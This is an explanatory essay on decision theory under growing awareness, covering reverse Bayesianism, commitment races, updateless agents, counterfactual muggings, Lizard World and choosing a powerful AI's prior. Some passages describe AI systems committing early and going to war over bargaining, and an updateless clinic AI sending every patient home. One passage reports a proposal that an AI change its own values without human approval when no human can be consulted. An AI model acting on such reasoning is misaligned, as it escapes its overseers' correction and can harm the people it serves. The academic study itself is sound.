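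Alice needs a rule other than ordinary updating to set r. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent whose awareness grows keeps the ratios between its old credences. If it thought rain twice as likely as snow before it heard of sleet, it should still think so afterwards. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that this rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. The rule alone allows Alice any r from 0 to 1, because she began with only one type of predictor in mind and so has no ratios to preserve.

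Reverse Bayesianism can also conflict with other reasonable ways of setting a prior. Suppose Alice knows that the predictor comes from one of six factories, which she considers equally likely, and then realizes that one factory may make a stubborn model as well as a normal one. Reverse Bayesianism keeps each factory at 1/6. If she splits that factory's probability evenly between its two models, the stubborn one gets 1/12, or about 8%, and she dares. If she instead treats all seven models as equally likely, the stubborn one gets 1/7, or about 14%, and she swerves.

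Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results in every case. She thinks we have to look at the attitudes an agent was already disposed to have towards propositions it had not considered. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers her counterexamples by dividing the problem into two stages. An agent must work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones before it can spread its credences over the enlarged set. In the factory example, the first stage would settle whether Alice has learned something about one factory or about the whole list of models.

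Another approach is to reserve some probability in advance for "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Many reject catch-alls because nobody knows how to choose a probability for one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that this is no reason to do without them. On this view, an agent whose awareness grows is drawing finer distinctions within possibilities her beliefs already covered. If Alice had given 5% to "some other kind of predictor" and kept her other credences in place, the stubborn type could get at most 5% and she would go on daring, though with 30% in the catch-all she might swerve. A catch-all could also have made her more cautious before the game, but to calculate the value of daring she would have had to guess how predictors she had never imagined would respond.

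In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the conservative principle behind ordinary updating also applies when awareness grows. The principle is to leave unchanged any credence that new information does not directly affect. In the abstract of a later talk, Stefánsson reports their conclusion that rationality places hardly any general constraints on how beliefs should change. If they are right, two open-minded agents with the same history could reasonably settle on 5% and 30%, and only one of them would crash.

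Who raises the new possibility also matters. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who contracts with someone whose costs she does not know. She may learn of types with higher costs than any she had considered. The paper notes an argument against using reverse Bayesianism here, which is that the other party may have expanded her awareness for strategic reasons, so the beliefs she forms could be incompatible with that party's incentives. It therefore applies the rule only to types that the principal cannot rule out once she is aware of them. Alice could run a similar test by asking what each type of predictor gains by daring, but it would rule out neither type, because a stubborn predictor always dares and a normal one gains by daring against anyone who will swerve.

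### Reasons to commit early

Stefánsson argues that the constraints are much stricter when an agent expects its awareness to grow. Alice might suspect, before the game, that some future discovery will make her swerve. By her first prior, which contains only normal predictors, staying open to that discovery would lower her payoff from 0 to −1. She would therefore like to close her mind beforehand, though by her later prior (with r at 30%) doing so lowers her payoff by 2 per meeting. Macé and colleagues leave open the question of when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind. One reason they suggest is that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

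Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when many agents reason like this. He considers agents that choose acts purely by their expected consequences and ignore how the options arose. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. An agent is late if it has already learned of the other's commitment when it chooses, so being first has little to do with clock time.

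Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early, before it has thought about what it is committing to. According to Kokotajlo, agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing before the others. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about bargaining and resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each counts the other's reasonable request as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war. He says he once resolved to be updateless himself, soon after hearing of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

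The race also affects p, which Alice's designer has to estimate, because an agent that someone else has committed to daring is a stubborn predictor for Alice. If every designer believes that p is 2% and installs daring, p will be 100% when their agents meet, and each agent will lose 10 per meeting when it could have lost 1. A designer therefore can't estimate p from past encounters alone, since p partly depends on what other designers conclude from those encounters.

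### Whether a general rule could say when to use information

Martín Soto argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine when its future acts should depend on future information. Alice's game fits his claim, because someone who doesn't know p can't tell whether she should respond to the predictor's move. Making her reply depend on that move gains her 9 against a stubborn predictor and loses her 1 against a normal one, so it is worthwhile if 9p is greater than 1 − p, which again means a p above 1/10.

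Soto argues that an agent doesn't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, a predictor can exploit that dependence too. If it doesn't, the agent has fixed its policy in advance, and agents with different priors will fix different policies, which may clash. He thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

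Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argues that their policies already allow for what they may learn, so information harms them only if another agent deliberately punishes them for having it. Soto agrees, but worries that an agent must choose its policy using its prior, which may be a poor guide.

Yudkowsky has also argued that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it. If he considers $5 each fair and the other person demands $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person gains nothing by making it, however early they commit to it.

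His rule also works in Chicken if a normal predictor can foresee Alice's probabilities but not the result of each random draw. If the predictor's payoffs mirror hers and she dares back with probability k, daring is worth −10k to the predictor and swerving is worth −1, so any k above 10% deters him. With k just above 10%, Alice gets 0 from normal predictors and loses about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average against stubborn ones, so the policy is worth about −1.9p.

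| Policy | Value if p is 2% | Value if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.20 | −3.00 |
| Yield to a dare | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dare back just over 10% of the time | about −0.04 | about −0.57 |

Randomizing makes the policy much less sensitive to the designer's estimate of p, but more sensitive to her estimate of how much the predictor loses in a crash. The mixed policy is better than yielding until p reaches about 53%, so a designer who confuses 2% with 30% now loses nothing. But if the predictor loses only 5 in a crash, he will dare unless k is above 20%. An Alice who dares back about 10% of the time then faces a dare in every meeting and loses an average of 1.9 each time, nearly twice what she would lose by yielding.

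Soto's answer to Yudkowsky concerns a similar dependence. The other person may sincerely believe that $6 is his fair share. Then about one deal in six fails, so he averages about $5, you average about $3.33, and $1.67 of the $10 is lost. He may also punish people whose idea of fairness differs from his, to make them adopt his. Yudkowsky doubts that highly intelligent agents would play this way, and expects them to bargain so that nobody gains by trying to outthink the other. Soto regards that expectation as one more idea of fairness, which an agent with a different prior might not share.

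Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, says he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he cannot solve, and said he had been describing features a solution should have. His rule still shows that closing one's mind early can itself invite exploitation. An agent that fears conflict and has not thought of the rule might commit to accepting any offer above $2. If it is closed-minded, it will keep accepting such offers even after it learns of the better policy.

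### Answers from 2025 and 2026

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that each side commit before simulating the other, so that neither can threaten the other into submission and neither has to hurry. To limit the damage if their demands overlap, each side destroys part of what an overly greedy partner takes, plus a little more in response to its own losses. For example, if both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%.

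Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent gains by adding an exception to its commitment and yielding to anyone who became immovable without knowing of the exception, since the exception cannot have encouraged them. But if many agents reason this way, becoming immovable in ignorance becomes advantageous again, and the race may resume. The author still thought the penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

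Another proposal, from 2025, widens open-mindedness so that an agent accepts any improvement in its reasoning that a wiser version of itself would endorse, including new principles for setting priors. This would help an Alice who chose r by a bad rule. But someone has to define "wiser" in advance. If the definition mentions priors, for instance, an agent that later rejects thinking about belief in terms of priors is still bound to do so.

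In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for reducing the harm from failed bargaining without settling who should yield. In one example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Making these commitments revocable might not help, because an AI that will back down when demands conflict encourages others to demand more. The group instead studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with.

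In Chicken, both drivers might agree to use padded cars, so that a crash gives Alice −5 rather than −10. If her designer installed a p of 2% and the true value were 30%, always daring would then give her −1.5 on average, and the wrong prior would lower her payoff by 0.5 per meeting instead of 2. But the padding also raises the value of p below which she dares from 1/10 to 1/5, so an Alice who believes p is 15% would now dare instead of yielding. The agenda anticipates this problem and says that agents should bargain as if conflict were still as bad as before, and that others will agree to the change only if it does not encourage higher demands. It also cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who give conditions under which no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. If Alice's game met those conditions, a crash would give her no less than −1.

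Some of these improvements may be available only to agents that adopt them early. One kind is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent takes on so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really values. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer could rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult a human. The developer would have to write in this exception before the AI needs it.

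## Repeated requests about one coin, and imagined worlds that punish a policy

Alice loses at most 9 from a wrong prior in one game of Chicken. An agent that never updates may act on the same mistake for years, so its designer has to decide whether it should ever stop using the prior she gave it. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) examines this question using a counterfactual mugging that never ends.

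### The same coin every week

As in the usual case, the predictor's fair coin has landed tails, and she asks the agent for $100. A week later she asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says she will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, she would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent gave up $100.

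Demski assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the last and that the agent discounts the future, which keeps the totals finite. Let d be today's value of a dollar paid next week, and let aₙ be 1 if the policy pays in week n and 0 if it refuses. Before the toss each payment is worth $4,950, as in a single mugging, so counting from week 0 the policy's ex ante value is

V = 4,950 · Σₙ dⁿ · aₙ

Every week in which the agent pays adds to the sum, so the best policy is to pay every time. If d is 0.999, that policy is worth $4.95 million before the toss and costs $100,000 in today's money if the coin lands tails. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000. A strictly updateless agent never stops paying, because it repeats the calculation each week with the same prior and gets the same answer.

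Demski expects that many people who would gladly pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the predictor uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Some readers did not feel this way, and one said the endless requests resemble a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

If the coin was fair, every payment is justified under the build-time standard. Repetition does more damage when the prior is wrong. Suppose the predictor used a trick coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, but the designer gave the agent a prior of 50%. Paying then loses $49.50 a week on average, or about $2,600 a year, and the agent cannot detect the bias from repeated tosses because the coin was tossed only once.

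### Lizard World

When theorists say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging, they usually assume that its prior matches the probabilities in the story. Demski asks how the agent would get such a convenient prior. A more realistic agent has existed for some time and has seen enough to be confident that it is facing a mugging. This confidence does not guarantee that an updateless agent pays, because other possibilities in its original prior may also affect the choice.

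That condition is hard to meet. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior. A standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Such a prior includes very odd worlds, such as Demski's imagined Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They greatly reward an agent whose policy matches an updating agent's, including in how it would act on Earth.

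Let L be the prior weight of Lizard World, R the reward, and 1 − L the weight of Earth. If the agent is on Earth, a policy of paying in a single mugging is worth $4,950. If it is in Lizard World, the same policy forfeits R. An updateless agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth if

L · R > (1 − L) · 4,950

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% (Demski's figure) | $4,950 |
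| 10% | $44,550 |
| 1% | $490,050 |
| 0.1% | $4,945,050 |
| One in a million | about $4.95 billion |

The agent refuses even though it can see it is on Earth, where no lizard will reward it. If the lizards give a single reward for a lifetime of updating, that reward must outweigh everything the agent could gain on Earth by being updateless. For the weekly mugging, worth $4.95 million, a Lizard World with a weight of 1% would need to offer more than $490 million. If the lizards reward each refusal separately, the figures in the table apply to each mugging.

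Refusing a mugger is fairly harmless, and an updating agent would do it too. But a broad prior may also include worlds that reward much worse conduct. Suppose the clinic's software were updateless and gave 0.1% weight to a world whose inhabitants reward it for treating nobody on Earth. Treating nobody does 5,400 more units of harm per 1,000 patients than treating those who test positive. The software would send every patient home if the imagined reward were more than about 5.4 million units.

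### Why evidence does not help

A commenter asked whether updating agents have the same problem. Such an agent might start with a high credence in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one.

Demski grants that this can happen but thinks updateless agents are much worse off. Suppose an updating agent gives the god a 1% chance and values the reward at 1,000 and a lifetime of apples at 5. Abstaining is worth 10, so it abstains. If the hypothesis also predicts a visible miracle in half of all years, and miracles never happen otherwise, two years without one reduce the god's probability to about 0.25%. Abstaining is then worth only about 2.5, and the agent starts eating apples. Designers can also correct an updating agent directly by giving it feedback on the value it expects from each act.

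An updateless agent on Earth can see where it is, which is far stronger evidence against Lizard World than two years without a miracle. The evidence makes no difference because the agent's policy still has to do well by the original weights. Feedback about values doesn't change those weights either, and Demski doubts that a preference for simple hypotheses would remove such worlds from the prior.

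The contrast is weaker for the god the commenter had in mind, who does nothing noticeable before people die. No observation is evidence against that god, so an updating agent, too, must have started with a low enough credence. The commenter suggested that a reasonable prior would solve both problems by giving such beings little weight. As the table shows, a low weight is not enough if the imagined reward has no upper limit. It would be enough if the agent's utilities had one. For example, if nothing could be worth more than $10 million to the agent, a Lizard World with a weight below about 0.05% could not change its answer to a single mugging.

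Another commenter replied that imagined worlds might cancel each other out. For every world that rewards refusing, there may be another that punishes it, and only the difference affects the agent. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. He now says that if an agent has a broad prior that wasn't designed with this problem in mind, imagined worlds will probably influence it more, in many situations, than what it knows about its own world. A small imbalance can be enough. Suppose worlds that reward refusing with $10 million have a total weight of 1%, and worlds that reward paying with the same amount have 0.9%. Across these worlds, a policy of refusing gains $10,000 more in expectation than a policy of paying, which is about twice what the agent would gain on Earth by paying.

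### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to define learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated on its first n observations.

The condition he calls Learning-UDT requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior and every updated version, which is possible only if the same acts come to be optimal under all of them. In the weekly mugging, paying is always optimal under P₀, but refusing is always optimal under P₁, which takes account of the report of tails. A designer who insists on Learning-UDT must therefore narrow the prior to exclude worlds in which conduct on one branch of possibility affects payoffs on another forever.

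The other condition, Eventual Learning, changes the agent instead of restricting its prior. At time t, the agent follows the best policy under P_f(t), where f(t) never falls and grows without limit. For example, the agent might use each observation 100 weeks late. In the weekly mugging, it would pay for 100 weeks and then stop, having lost $10,000. The agent would have received $1 million if the coin had landed heads. By its original prior, it gives up an expected $4,950 each later week it refuses.

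The delay preserves some of the advantages of being updateless. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent always chooses by beliefs that predate the latest toss, so it keeps paying, and by then it has learned from earlier weeks that she is honest and accurate. It also stops worrying about lizards 100 weeks after it first sees Earth. But Eventual Learning doesn't require a delay. An agent with f(t) = t satisfies the condition by updating on everything immediately, and it never pays. Demski wants a slower rate. He offers the condition mainly to show what updateless agents lack, and he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

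An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own world only when it has a good reason, and that learning means ignoring that reason. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. People who set decision problems stipulate that the prior is right, but an agent that starts with a broad prior has no guarantee of this. The critic also says that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to be updateless. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't want to rewrite themselves too.

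Demski and two co-authors published such a proof in *Understanding Trust* in March 2025. It assumes "Policy Fairness", meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires itself does as well as one that pretends to and then acts as if it had. Every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so an agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent judges "equally good" by its own prior. The theorem also applies to an agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 50%, and that agent has no wish to change the weight. The theorem therefore does not help a designer who fears she has installed a bad prior.

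### Bargaining between heads and tails

Demski also considers treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. In his example, the predictor will make only five requests, and the agent has $500 whichever way the coin lands. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximizing the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between two parties, if we assume that both would end up with nothing without an agreement.

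| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice. An ordinary updateless agent that cares only about average wealth would pay all five times, so the bargain lowers average wealth by $14,850 compared with that agent's choice. That agent would be content with two payments only if it were indifferent to each further one, which requires it to give heads a probability of 1 in 101. Following the bargain therefore amounts to treating a fair coin as heavily biased towards tails.

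The example does not show that the agent needs a new prior, though. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of its factors' logarithms, so an updateless agent with a 50% prior would also pay exactly twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. It would stop there because losing its last few hundred dollars would lower its utility so much. If it started with $5,000, it would pay all five times under the same rule.

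The answer also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In a sequel, *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski proposes that the agent should then fall back on an updating agent's policy, and that the parties should maximize the product of their gains over that fallback. An updating agent never pays the mugger, so it keeps its $500 after tails. Any payment would leave the tails branch worse off than the fallback, so no bargain is possible if heads and tails are the parties.

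The result is worse if the parties are Earth and Lizard World. The lizards reward exactly what the fallback prescribes, so any departure from it makes Lizard World worse off. The agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth, however little weight Lizard World has and however small the reward. A plain updateless agent would refuse only above the thresholds calculated earlier. Demski acknowledges the related weakness that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values can block improvements that would benefit all the others. He suggests that the policy might only need to satisfy a winning coalition of hypotheses.

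### An engineer who expects punishment

Punishers may also be real. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz's engineer will not build a kind of agent that somebody is set to punish. The agents at risk are functional agents, which follow Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and choose the output of their decision function, not just a single act. The punisher offers them only bad and worse options and gives causal agents excellent ones.

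The stakes determine how many punishers the engineer would have to expect before she should build a causal agent instead of a functional one. Suppose a functional agent wins $979,000 more than a causal one from each Newcomb predictor it meets, and loses $2 million more to each punisher. If the agent will meet only predictors and punishers, she should build the causal one once she expects punishers to make up more than about a third of its encounters.

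For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates with its twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it minds the twin's prison sentence, and it would refuse blackmail if it were also vengeful. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His preference therefore depends partly on a belief about the environment. An engineer who expected her agent to meet copies of itself and people who read its code might reasonably choose differently.

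Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every setting. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose description comes first in the alphabet. It does badly almost everywhere, but it wins if a predictor rewards the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. They conclude that we can't learn from such cases which theory is better for making decisions. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how an agent arrives at one-boxing, as long as it does so predictably. By this definition, Schwarz's problem is unfair because the punisher responds to the algorithm itself.

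Schwarz replies that this criterion favours functional decision theory. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on what is already in the opaque box as well as on the agent's behaviour. A commenter defended functional decision theory by arguing that no theory can protect an agent from someone who punishes the agent for starting with that theory. That is a good reason not to blame the theory for the loss, but it doesn't help the engineer, whose agent loses the $2 million whether or not the game was fair.

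### A losing problem for every theory

A problem can be designed to work against a particular theory even if its payoffs depend only on behaviour. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) shows how to construct such a problem for any theory, which he calls XDT. The agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and is empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

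| What XDT permits | In the opaque box | XDT agent gets | An agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, an agent that does the opposite of what XDT says is $1,000 richer. In the last row, an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any XDT agent and better than some. Patching XDT to handle this case produces a new theory, and the same recipe applies to it. Giving the agent a different prior doesn't avoid the problem in general, because if a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the person filling the box can check what the theory permits for that prior.

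Skalse argues that the problem isn't obviously unfair. Whoever fills the boxes need not know who will play or what theory the player follows, and every player faces the same boxes and gets the same result from the same act. A causal theorist also can't complain that some players receive better options than others, as they can in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty in a footnote. If someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of their functional agent, Fiona, then Fiona always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. They think it would be fairer to compare her result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know a general way to convert one problem into the other.

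One reply to the counterexample is that the two agents face different problems. An XDT agent that knows it follows XDT can infer from its own choice what the opaque box holds, while a rival learns nothing about the box from its own choice. Skalse therefore distinguishes physical equivalence, where the same acts have the same results, from experiential equivalence, where the agents observe the same things, and epistemic equivalence, where they assign the same probability to every proposition. The XDT agent and its rival are equivalent in the first two senses but not the third. If fair comparisons require epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails, but many comparisons in Newcomb's problem are then unfair too, since a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can each foresee their own choice also have different beliefs about the box.

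XDT's defenders might also say that taking the transparent box is right for an XDT agent, because if XDT recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward. The rival who takes the $2,000 has presumably not made a mistake, so the rational choice would depend on which theory an agent already follows.

### How far the ranking depends on beliefs

If Skalse's problem is admissible, no procedure does at least as well as every other in all problems that reward only behaviour. A designer who wants an overall ranking must then decide how much each problem counts, which requires beliefs about which problems her agent will face. She would need such beliefs even if Skalse's problem were excluded. Muggings with a fair coin and with the trick coin are both fair problems by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but they require opposite policies. If she has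 to install one answer without knowing which coin the predictor uses, she must estimate how likely each coin is.

It is less clear whether their definition excludes the lizards. They regard it as unfair to punish an agent in one problem for what it does in another, and the lizards seem unfair by that standard because they reward an agent in Lizard World for what it does on Earth. But in counterfactual mugging the predictor rewards an agent after heads for what it would do after tails, and the definition allows this only if heads and tails belong to a single problem. Someone could likewise count Earth and Lizard World as a single problem.

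A ranking can depend on the designer's beliefs and still hold across a wide range of them. A designer should install an agent that pays in a single mugging unless she thinks the chance of heads is below about 1%, and Schwarz's engineer can build a functional agent unless she expects a great many punishers. Skalse's boxes cost an XDT agent $1,000, but this need not worry a designer who doubts that anyone will set them up. Designers with different beliefs could agree on all these cases. They are less likely to agree about Lizard World if utilities have no upper limit, because the answer then depends on the product of a tiny probability and an enormous reward, and nobody has a good way to estimate either.

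## Choosing the prior of a powerful AI when people are unsure of their own

If an agent may act for decades on the prior it starts with, its designer needs to know which prior to give it. Demski imagines a case in which people have discovered the correct human utility function and know how to build a powerful updateless AI that maximizes it, so they only have to choose its prior.

### Too broad or too well informed

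As Lizard World showed, an updateless AI with a broad prior like Solomonoff's will sacrifice people's interests to worlds nobody believes in. A very well-informed prior has the opposite fault. An AI that starts out knowing every digit of pi will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging over a digit that went against it, though people who have not calculated the digit would want it to pay. The AI is like a man who knows his house will never burn down and so refuses to join an insurance fund that his neighbours are right to join.

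Demski's imaginary critic therefore recommends giving the AI the same prior people have, so that it accepts and rejects the same bets they would. But people cannot write down their own prior.

### Two candidate priors

The critic suggests that the AI study people and estimate their prior. Suppose two candidates remain, P₁ and P₂. People cannot tell which one is theirs, but the AI will be able to. Suppose also that P₂ is bad enough to lead to a catastrophe, as judged by P₁, even if the AI gives each candidate half the weight. The critic concludes that the AI should update on which candidate is right. Demski answers that the critic has then given up strict updatelessness.

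To test this, suppose the AI can launch a project with an expected value of −1,000 under P₁ and +1,500 under P₂. If its prior is an even mixture of the two, the project's expected value is 250, so the AI launches it.

Updating might not stop the launch. If the AI treats P₁ and P₂ as rival opinions about the project, learning that people hold P₁ changes its estimate of the project only if people's opinions are evidence about it. Otherwise the project is still worth 250, and an updating AI with the same mixed prior launches it too.

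The designer can avoid this by having the AI score each policy using whichever prior people turn out to hold. Launching only if people hold P₂ is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, compared with 250 for launching regardless. The AI finds out what people believe before it acts, even if it isn't an updating agent, because "launch only if they hold P₂" is the best policy.

A commenter made the same point to Demski using an example with two envelopes. One holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. If an updateless AI has time for the computation, it runs it and opens the envelope with $100. If it doesn't have time, it opens neither, because opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average. The commenter could not see what updating would add.

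### Rainbows and puppies

Demski replied with an example about values, and he set out the full calculation in *Geometric UDT*. People value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI can tell which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows and nothing if they don't. Puppies are harder to produce in bulk, so filling the world with them is worth 90 if people value puppies and nothing if they don't.

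If we use each hypothesis to value only what the AI makes in the world where that hypothesis is true, an updateless AI follows the evidence. That policy is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50. If the evidence is equally reliable in both worlds, following it is better as long as it is right more than about 53% of the time.

Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would make in the other world also counts at full value. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

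| Policy | Average if hypotheses count only their own world | Nosy: people value rainbows | Nosy: people value puppies | Nosy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless AI now always makes rainbows, even when it can see that people want puppies. Learning what people value is now so useless that doing the opposite of what they want scores as well as doing what they want. The build-time and later-information standards usually agree, but here they don't, because the payoff after one discovery depends on what the AI would have done after the other.

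In this example, the failure requires a good deal of nosiness. If, under each hypothesis, things in the other world are worth a fraction k of what they are worth in its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + k), which exceeds the 95 from learning only if k is above 0.9. That threshold is the ratio of the two prizes, so if filling a world with puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, always making rainbows would be better than learning for any k above 0.1.

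### Whether such hypotheses make sense

The commenter who gave the envelope example doubted that nosy hypotheses make sense. In that example, such a hypothesis would have to imply that the left envelope holds the $100 even in the world where the right envelope holds it.

Demski answers that one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics contains a description of both worlds whether or not anyone simulates them. A person who cares about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules), even if no computer ever displays them, has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect. For example, the puppy world might contain a predictor who simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what the AI does there.

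He adds that his argument does not depend on nosy hypotheses making sense. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to remove without learning. If nosy hypotheses always made sense, that would count against his argument, because the AI's losses would then be like the $100 that an agent reasonably gives up in a counterfactual mugging.

The project is a less exotic case for priors, as opposed to values. Someone who holds P₁ thinks that the project is dangerous whatever people believe. So when the AI mixes P₁ and P₂, each opinion applies whether or not people hold it, and launching only if they hold P₂ is worth 125, half as much as launching regardless. Rival opinions about ordinary facts are nosy unless the designer makes each one apply only in the case where people hold it.

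Demski rejects the remedy of giving nosy hypotheses no weight, because human values may be nosy. Another commenter proposed telling the AI to match whatever values it finds in its own world, without asking what would be best across all worlds. That sets k to zero, but it ignores any concern people have for what happens in other worlds.

### A bargain between the hypotheses

Demski's own remedy is the bargain in which each hypothesis is a party and the fallback is what an updating agent would do. If V_h(π) is the value of policy π according to hypothesis h, and π₀ is the updating agent's policy, the AI maximizes the product

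Πₕ [ V_h(π) − V_h(π₀) ]

In the nosy example, the fallback is to make what people value, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Shifting effort from one product to the other helps one hypothesis only by hurting the other, so the AI sticks to the fallback. A commenter noticed that the formula needs one restriction, because two losses multiply to a positive number. An AI that made nothing would score (−100) × (−90) = 9,000, so the designer must exclude policies that leave either hypothesis worse off than under the fallback.

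Trade becomes possible if each world is well suited to producing what is valued under the other hypothesis. Suppose the AI could make 300 units' worth of puppies in the rainbow world and 300 units' worth of rainbows in the puppy world. Under the bargain, it would do both, and the result would be worth 300 units under each nosy hypothesis. People would be surrounded by the thing they do not value, which is an improvement only if their values really are nosy.

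Demski distinguishes an "honest" prior, the credences people actually have, from the "fair" prior that a bargain implies. In his example, the honest prior is even odds. The fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19, or about 47%, because at that weight a unit of effort is worth the same whichever product it goes to. All four policies in the table then tie, so installing the fair prior would not be enough to make the AI learn, and the fallback has to break the tie.

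This AI is worth 95 by the honest prior, when its designer could have had 100. One critic of the proposal said that always making rainbows is the right answer, because under both hypotheses it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski accepts this if the even odds are the best description of what people want. If the odds instead express people's uncertainty about their true values, he argues, they should prefer the bargain because they know it serves those values better, whatever they are.

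The table supports the weaker claim that the bargain never does worse than an updating AI under either hypothesis. But if people truly have nosy rainbow values, the bargain gives them 100, when always making rainbows would have given them 200. Compared with always making rainbows, it raises the worst result from 0 to 90 and lowers the average by 5. Many people would accept that exchange, but it reflects an aversion to risk that the example's utilities don't include.

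### From the AI's position to people's

Demski extends the argument to people, who are also unsure which prior is right and so should also be ready to change the one they reason from. He first describes this as uncertainty about their own beliefs, then decides that it is closer to uncertainty about which beliefs they endorse. The distinction matters because if the AI discovered that people's prior was full of superstition, they would probably want it to use a better one, even though the superstitious prior was truly theirs.

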